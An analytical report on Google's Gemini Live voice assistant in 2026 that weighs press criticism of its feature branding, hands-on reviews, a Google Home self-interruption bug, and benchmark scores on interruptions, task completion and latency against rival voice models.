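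The criticism came from TechCrunch, an American technology news site. WorldPing's *Google's Gemini has a branding problem* is a short summary that credits TechCrunch with the original article. *Gemini від Google має проблеми з брендингом* (Сизов, 2026) appears to be a full Ukrainian translation. It contains the same examples as 何's article and the same quotation from Justine Moore, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z.

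何's article appeared at 8:42 a.m. on 27 August in Taiwan, when it was still the evening of 26 August in New York, so TechCrunch must have published its criticism on the day of Google's announcement. On 28 August, Begeek's *Google veut simplifier Gemini, mais son interface reste trop complexe* (2026) made the same points with the same quotation. The articles from Taiwan, Ukraine and France are best counted as repeats of a single complaint.

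Google's announcement promised that users would not have to guess whether a task needed Spark, Daily Brief or a quick inbox search. TechCrunch's writer found this absurd, because Google had given each feature its own brand and place in the app's menu. In the writer's view, a user should be able to type a request and let the AI decide whether it needs an agent.

The writer considered Spark one of the most useful parts of Gemini and objected only to its separate identity. Daily Brief was worse in practice. It mixed urgent information with unwanted suggestions, such as a prompt to continue research from an earlier chat. It also brought up the user's old Google searches, which the writer found creepy. Someone who once searched for college scholarships or animal rescue does not necessarily want an AI to raise the subject later.

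TechCrunch criticized other companies as well as Google. Users of Anthropic's Claude had to choose between "chat" and "Cowork", and ChatGPT had separate "Chat" and "Work" modes. The writer preferred Apple's approach of improving tools that people already use, such as the camera and Spotlight search. Moore's remark, which is part of this wider argument, was about assistants that people reach by text message. She argued that people would rather message a contact than open an app. 何 placed the remark directly after a description of Gemini's icons, so it looks like a comment on Gemini.

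Barlow had made a similar complaint about Gemini's names in early 2025. In TechRadar's *You only need to see this screenshot once*, he showed the long list of options in the Gemini app on an iPhone and urged Google to simplify it, as OpenAI had promised to do with ChatGPT. In September, Singh (2026) blamed Google for copying Apple's habit of naming every feature in *Here's how I'd fix Google's AI branding*. TechCrunch agreed that Google had a problem but had held Apple up as the better example.

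### Does Gemini Live make users choose a tool?

Google's promise was about spoken conversation in Gemini Live, while TechCrunch's criticism was about icons and menus on a screen. In Joshi's example from the announcement, a user asks what the day looks like and then has Gemini Live add events to a calendar, without first opening Spark. If that works reliably, someone talking to Gemini Live avoids the choice that TechCrunch complained about.

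But according to Thurrott, Google told users to ask, "What's my daily brief?", which includes the feature's name. Someone who has never heard of Daily Brief would be more likely to ask, "Did I miss anything important?" To meet Google's aim, the assistant must treat the two questions alike, and the instruction does not show whether it does.

The names also matter when a feature is missing. Only subscribers in the United States could use Spark and Daily Brief by voice, and the two features required different plans. A user in France who asks Gemini Live to plan a week of dinners and write the grocery list may need to know what Spark is to understand why the assistant cannot pass the job to it.

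Google later removed one of the choices on the screen. In October, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported that Google was combining Spark with the main Gemini chat. That is close to what TechCrunch had asked for, although Google may have planned the change before August.

None of this concerns interruptions, live visuals or mixed languages, and an assistant that always chooses the right tool could still talk over its user.

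### What did Android Central try?

The most detailed account of using Gemini Live in 2026 is Brady Snyder's *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, which he wrote for Android Central after the app's May redesign. His screenshots show the new design on a Razr Fold, a folding phone. At the time, Gemini Live ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model from March.

Snyder had thought of Gemini Live as closer to "a party trick" than an everyday tool. The old version filled the screen with a moving waveform, and he could not see or use anything the assistant had said until he ended the conversation. The redesign shrank the waveform and put the assistant's words and pictures in the space that freed up.

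He described several uses:

- **Text.** He could copy a reply, export it to Google Docs or turn it into a Gmail draft, all without ending the conversation.
- **Pictures.** He could ask for an image, see it immediately and then talk through changes.
- **Other apps.** Gemini Live shrank to a small circle while he used the phone for something else, and he could keep talking to it.

Snyder wrote that the old Gemini Live could never work with pictures in the way he described. But Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* already listed image generation among Gemini Live's connections in April, before the redesign. The new part was therefore probably seeing and changing the picture during the conversation.

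He criticized the ordinary chat screen, where Google had put tools and attachments together in one menu, which made them harder to find, and had removed the suggestions that helped people discover new features. He reported no failures in Gemini Live itself, but he was recommending a design he liked and did not set out to find mistakes.

Snyder interrupted Gemini Live by tapping the screen. A tap stops the reply without the software having to detect speech over the assistant's own voice or decide whether "mm-hm" means "stop". Tapping is useful in a noisy room, but it is not evidence that the assistant handles spoken interruptions well.

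He had also used the camera to get help with his plants' health and his apartment's layout. Both tasks suit a model that receives about one picture a second, because plants and furniture stay still. He did not say how accurate the advice was, or mention languages.

### Less favourable experiences

Android Authority was much less favourable in November 2025. Its writer, who paid for Google's AI Pro plan, had looked forward to using Gemini Live on a smart speaker without needing a wake word before every request. After using it extensively on a phone, the writer was far less excited and concluded that ChatGPT's voice mode "handily beats Gemini Live". Google has since replaced the live model more than once, so this verdict is weak evidence of how the two compare now.

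Snyder compared the new screen with the old one, while Android Authority compared Google's assistant with ChatGPT. Gemini Live could therefore have become much more convenient by June 2026 and still have given worse answers than ChatGPT.

The clearest complaint about interruptions came from people with Google Home speakers and displays. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 14 September that Gemini Live could pick up its own voice on some of these devices, interrupt itself and get stuck in a loop. One user called it unusable, and others reported crashes and repeated replies.

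This can happen with the timers. A user asks for a ten-minute timer, and the assistant confirms it aloud. The microphone picks up the confirmation, and Gemini Live treats it as a new request and sets a second timer. Echo cancellation should remove the assistant's voice before it reaches the speech detector, but this is hard on a smart speaker because a fairly loud loudspeaker sits in the same small box as the microphones. Some drivers had run into a similar loop earlier in the year with Android Auto, which runs phone apps on a car's screen and plays their sound through the car's speakers.

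Google confirmed the Google Home problem and told users that improvements were coming, but did not give a date for a complete fix. The complaints came from users who had noticed the fault, so they do not show how common it was. They also concern home devices, and phones may not have the same problem. Still, Gemini Live was interrupting itself on some Google products more than two weeks after TechRadar's headline.

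*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that by late November some users were warming to Gemini for Home, the version of the assistant on Google's speakers and displays, and had noticed faster responses. Google had finished speeding up common smart-home commands, had fixed a bug with follow-up commands, and was rolling out an improved Gemini Live on the same devices. Faster responses to commands such as switching off the lights are not evidence of how well the assistant handles spoken interruptions.

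### Which accounts bear on the three abilities?

| Account | Basis | Ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey, March 2026 | Announcement, plus use of the previous model | Interruptions | Google had fixed the problem |
| TechRadar, August 2026 | Announcement | All three | Much improved |
| 何, August 2026 | TechRadar's report | All three | Much improved |
| TechRadar, February 2025 | First-hand, with Spanish words | Languages | No clear improvement |
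| SeasonKing, May 2025 | First-hand, searching a room | Live visuals | Found the object only from close up |
| Android Authority, November 2025 | First-hand, on a phone | None in particular | Worse than ChatGPT |
| Android Central, after the May 2026 redesign | First-hand, on a phone | Live visuals, and interruptions by tapping | Very useful |
| Android Authority's translation trial, September 2026 | First-hand, from Hindi to English | Languages, but only translation | It worked |
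| Google Home users, September 2026 | First-hand, on home devices | Interruptions | Gemini Live interrupted itself |

Both reports that cover all three abilities are based on Google's August briefing. Every first-hand account in the table predates Google's release of Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September, so none can show whether that model is better.

Li's September article on Gemini 3.8 Live and the December reports on Gemini 4 Live by McNeal and TestingCatalog are announcement coverage. They help establish which products got the new models, but they contain no independent judgement of how well the models handle a user who talks over them.

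Even a careful hands-on review can miss a common fault. If an assistant fails to stop correctly for one interruption in ten, and each attempt is independent, a reviewer who interrupts it ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no failures. If it fails one time in five, the chance is still about 11%. A reviewer can quickly notice a speaker that keeps answering itself, but would need many more attempts, with the same interruptions on the old and new models, to detect a modest improvement.

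## What do tests of Google's live models show?

Gemini 3.8 Live handles the timing of a conversation much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model it replaced. It scored 96.1% on a combined test of pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, while the older model scored 74.3%. The scores are from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of voice models, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, as of late November 2026. Most other published tests of Google's live models measure something else, such as reasoning, task completion or speed.

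### Was Gemini 3.5 Live ever tested?

Google does not appear to have published a score for Gemini 3.5 Live. Google DeepMind's full list of model cards, *Model cards*, does not include one for it. The next card for a conversational model, updated on 24 September, covers Gemini 3.8 Live and its Extended Thinking version. Google DeepMind's product page compares those two models with "our predecessor, Gemini 3.1".

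Artificial Analysis lists eight versions of Google's voice models, but not 3.5 Live. Google had not released that model, so outside testers could hardly have measured it. Google presumably tested it privately, but without those results, the closest available comparison is between March's 3.1 Flash Live and the September models.

### What do the tests measure?

Only one of the main tests isolates what happens when the user speaks during a reply. Artificial Analysis calls it conversational dynamics, and built it from parts of Full Duplex Bench, which Lin and colleagues published in two versions in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes four categories, each scored as the percentage of cases the model gets right:

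- **Pauses.** The model should not start talking while the user stops to think.
- **Turn-taking.** It should reply when the user has finished.
- **Interruptions.** It should deal with the user's new question or change of subject.
- **Backchannels.** It should keep talking when the user says "yeah" or "mm-hmm".

Audio MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, tests models in longer spoken conversations. The model has to follow instructions, use what it heard earlier, avoid contradicting itself and cope with speakers who correct themselves. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for "a cake, no, biscuits", a good reply would suggest biscuits without nuts. All the speech comes from people and includes disfluencies, according to Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge*.

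Wu and Ding mention "interruptions" when they describe this test, but Scale AI's description covers only speakers who break off their own sentences, not people who talk over the assistant. The test is therefore weak evidence about the kind of interruption in TechRadar's headline.

ComplexFuncBench Audio tests function calling for travel bookings where one request depends on the result of another, as when an assistant may need a flight's arrival time before it can book a taxi. According to *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google turned a written test into synthetic speech, ran it through the Live API and used the original scoring software. The conversation is fixed in advance, so no user reacts to the assistant or interrupts it.

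In τ-Voice ("tau voice"), a test from the software company Sierra, the model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another AI model plays the caller. Version 2.0 has 150 tasks. The agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state, for example with the caller's booking moved to the correct flight. Some tasks also check the agent's actions or what it told the caller. Artificial Analysis averages three runs and warns that scores from versions 1.0 and 2.0 are not comparable.

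Big Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. In one, a person takes 10 steps, turns around, takes 4 steps and then 6 more, and turns around again. The question is whether the person is back at the starting point, and the answer is yes, because 4 + 6 = 10. Artificial Analysis also uses these questions to measure time to first audio, the delay before the first sound of the reply.

In the Speech Agent Arena, paid participants make two calls about the same task, such as booking a dental check-up, without knowing which models they are talking to, then must choose the call they preferred. Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons. For tasks that need outside software, it also measures how often the model sent the right final request.

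### Google's models compared

For the March model, the figures in brackets are for its lowest thinking setting and the others are for its highest. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Test | Who ran it | 3.1 Flash Live | 3.8 Live | 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 4 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational dynamics | Artificial Analysis | 74.3% (72.3%) | 96.1% | 91.9% | – |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Scale AI | 36.1% (26.8%) | – | – | – |
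| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Google | 90.8% | – | – | – |
| τ-Voice, probably 1.0 | Artificial Analysis | 37.7% (26.2%) | 30.1% | 68.6% | – |
| τ-Voice 2.0 | Reported by Google | – | – | 65.1%, probably this version | 79.6% with high thinking |
| Big Bench Audio | Artificial Analysis | 96.6% (71.3%) | 91.7% | 97.7% | – |
| Arena task success | Artificial Analysis | 71.8% (74.6%) | 93.2% | 89.1% | – |
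| Arena preference (Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1,062 (1,089) | 1,074 | 966 | – |
| Time to first audio | Artificial Analysis; Google for 4 Live | 2.99 s (0.96 s) | 1.18 s | 1.35 s | 0.39 s |

In March, Google published slightly lower Big Bench Audio scores for 3.1 Flash Live, 95.9% and 70.5%. Artificial Analysis also ran that test and has since improved the software that marks the answers, which probably explains the difference.

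The older τ-Voice scores are probably from version 1.0, since OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 39.8% in the November table, just as it did in June, before the new version.

### Did Google's models get better at interruptions?

The conversational dynamics score rose with each new model. The September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 30.3%, and the December version scored 44.0%. The March model, 3.1 Flash Live, scored 74.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%. The large gain in March gives some support to Humphrey, who wrote that month that Google had designed 3.1 Flash Live to fix interruptions. But that model still got about a quarter of the test wrong.

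The average doesn't show which of the four categories improved. If they count equally, 3.8 Live fell short of perfect scores by a total of 15.6 points (4 × 3.9), so it handled at least 84.4% of interruptions correctly. The March model's average is so low that it could have handled anywhere from none to all of them correctly. It is therefore very likely, but not certain, that the handling of interruptions improved.

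Users of the Gemini app may not get the full benefit, because Gemini Live apparently uses the Extended Thinking version. That version scored 91.9%, or about 8 mistakes in every 100 cases, twice as many as the plain version. In the same worst case, the Extended Thinking version would have handled only 67.6% of interruptions correctly.

The test also leaves out some of what happens in real conversations. As Artificial Analysis describes it, a model passes if it responds to what the user said, with no limit on how long it keeps talking first. If a user says "make it vegan" and the assistant talks for another two seconds before changing the recipe, it could still pass. None of the four categories covers a television in the background or a remark to someone else in the room.

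Echo is another gap in the tests, because the testers presumably send recordings directly to Google's servers, with no loudspeaker playing near a microphone. A model could score 96.1% and still interrupt itself on a smart speaker, as Gemini Live did on some Google Home devices in September.

### Why can a model complete tasks but handle interruptions badly?

Under τ-Voice's main rule, an agent can fail even if it handles an interruption better than one that passes. Suppose a caller asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Tuesday, then cuts in with "sorry, Wednesday". An agent that stops immediately and confirms the new day but never submits the change would fail, while one that talks over the caller for three seconds and then books Wednesday would pass.

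The two 3.8 models show a similar split. Extended Thinking scored 68.6% on τ-Voice and the plain version 30.1%, but the plain version did better on conversational dynamics. Handling interruptions well can help with tasks, because an agent that misses "Wednesday" when interrupted will book the wrong day. But a high task score doesn't measure how well the agent handled the interruption.

Google reported 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0 for Gemini 4 Live with high thinking. TestingCatalog gives 65.1% for "Gemini 3.8 Live" but doesn't specify which version. It was probably Extended Thinking, since the plain model did much worse on the older test. The gain is about 14 percentage points, though McNeal describes it as about 14%. The new model completed roughly 119 of the 150 tasks, 22% more than the 98 completed before.

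The Arena measures task completion with real callers. The plain 3.8 Live sent the right final request in 93.2% of eligible calls, compared with 74.6% for the March model on its lowest thinking setting.

These failures can be hard to notice. Artificial Analysis warns in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that a conversation can sound as though the model completed the action even when the request failed. For example, a caller might hang up believing they have a dentist appointment on Tuesday when none was booked.

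### Does a faster reply mean a quicker stop?

Time to first audio measures how quickly an assistant starts to speak, but a user who interrupts first needs it to stop. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Raon SpeechChat, from the games company Krafton, had the shortest time to first audio on the leaderboard, at 0.04 seconds, but Dong and colleagues found that it took 5.20 seconds to stop when a user interrupted. StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime, by contrast, took 8.83 seconds to start its replies but had the highest conversational dynamics score, 98.9%.

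Gemini 4 Live has a delay of 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the 1.18 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured for 3.8 Live. The improvement over Google's older models is smaller, because a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio had a delay of 0.63 seconds.

Users may notice less of a difference than these figures suggest. By default, the Live API waits about 800 milliseconds at the end of a turn, so a reply could not normally begin within 0.39 seconds. The measurement probably leaves out that wait or uses a shorter one. If it leaves out the wait for both models, and both use the default, the total delay falls from about 1.98 seconds to 1.19, which makes the reply about 1.7 times faster rather than three times.

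The fastest response time and the best task score may also come from different settings. Google reported 79.6% with high thinking, but did not say in its announcement posts whether the model starts speaking in 0.39 seconds on that setting. The March model took three times as long to respond on high thinking as on minimal.

Extended Thinking seems to have reduced this problem. It scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio with a delay of 1.35 seconds, while the March model took 2.99 seconds and scored 96.6%. But the first sound may not be the answer, because Extended Thinking narrates its progress while it reasons. According to TestingCatalog, Gemini 4 Live also acknowledges a complicated request right away and keeps talking while it works. A user may therefore hear "let me check that" after half a second but still wait several seconds for the result.

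Delays can also change after a model comes out. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a delay of 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting. By late August, the delay on the same setting was 1.14 seconds.

### Which models do people prefer to talk to?

The Arena launched on 24 August, two days before TechRadar's report, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in first place. People preferred talking to Google's existing model, even though its timing was worse than its main rivals'. On its lowest thinking setting, it had an Elo rating of 1,046 and a conversational dynamics score of 72.3%. GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting scored 95.3% on conversational dynamics but had an Elo rating of 914.

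In the calls that Artificial Analysis reviewed, the models people liked tended to respond quickly, sound natural and make few odd noises. Many of the tasks are short, such as asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours, so participants may have had little reason to interrupt. They also voted on the whole call, so a pleasant voice could make up for an assistant that was slow to stop talking when interrupted.

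By November, people liked the plain 3.8 Live about as much as the March model. It was rated 15 points below the March model on minimal thinking, which means people would choose the older model in about 52% of comparisons. That difference is too small to matter, since the margin of error for most models in September was about 30 points either way, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*.

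Extended Thinking did clearly worse than the plain version. The ratings imply that people would prefer the plain version in about 65% of comparisons. Speed can't fully explain this, because Extended Thinking started its replies only 0.17 seconds later, and the March model on high thinking was much slower than either but still had a rating of 1,062. People may have found the spoken progress reports tiresome in a call about pizza, but the ratings alone can't show why they voted that way.

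### How do rival models compare?

Google was late to reach this standard in conversational timing. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, from December 2024, scored 89.8% on conversational dynamics, and the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime scored 93.9%. Both did much better than the model Google released in March 2026. Gemini 3.8 Live caught up with the leading group but did not overtake it, as the November figures show:

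| Model | Conversational dynamics | Arena task success | Arena preference (Elo) | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1,074 | 1.18 s |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 91.9% | 89.1% | 966 | 1.35 s |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | 97.3% | 90.9% | 1,037 | 1.24 s |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 94.9% | 87.4% | 1,027 | 1.34 s |
| SpaceXAI Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 94.8% | 1,059 | 0.81 s |
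| ElevenLabs Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 94.1% | 87.1% | 990 | 0.57 s |
| Alibaba Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 98.4% | 77.8% | 798 | 1.54 s |

Grok Voice 3.0 is the strongest all-round rival. It scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.8 Live on timing and task success and responded faster, and people liked the two about equally. Qwen had excellent timing but the lowest preference rating in the table, which is another sign that Arena ratings depend mostly on qualities other than timing.

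Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, but it no longer measures how well a model handles interruptions. Conversational dynamics made up a third of the index when it launched in June, and the firm replaced that part with task success in August. Extended Thinking now scores 82.6 on the index, compared with 74.5 for the plain 3.8 Live, despite its lower score for timing. Phonic 1 leads with 87.1 but has no conversational dynamics score.

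τ-Voice 2.0 needs similar care when comparing companies. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to pass reasoning and function calls to a second model, following Sierra's default settings. Other models get only the shared instructions, so GPT-Live-1 does not take the test under quite the same conditions as Gemini.

### What about live visuals and mixed languages?

These tests provide almost no evidence about the other two promised abilities. The tests behind Artificial Analysis's voice leaderboard and the three in Google's March evaluation involve only speech, so a model could get every question right without receiving a camera image. When Google announced Gemini 4 Live in December, it reported scores for tasks and speed, but McNeal and TestingCatalog give none for proactive video, the model's main new visual feature.

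A useful test would replay the same camera sessions to the old and new models and ask about small print or an object that was in view for only a second.

The closest test of multilingual ability is τ-Voice 1.0, whose simulated callers include people with strong Bengali, Sichuan, French and Maharashtrian accents. The callers all speak English, so the test can show whether an agent understands an accent but not whether it can follow someone who switches between Hindi and English. Version 2.0 is also only in English.

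According to Artificial Analysis, which created Big Bench Audio, the test has only four kinds of question: logical arguments, directions, counting objects and working out who is lying. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's score of 95.9% therefore doesn't show that it was good at recognising languages. In its March evaluation, Google says the test measures five listening skills, including "accent/language identification", but it seems to have described a different benchmark by mistake.
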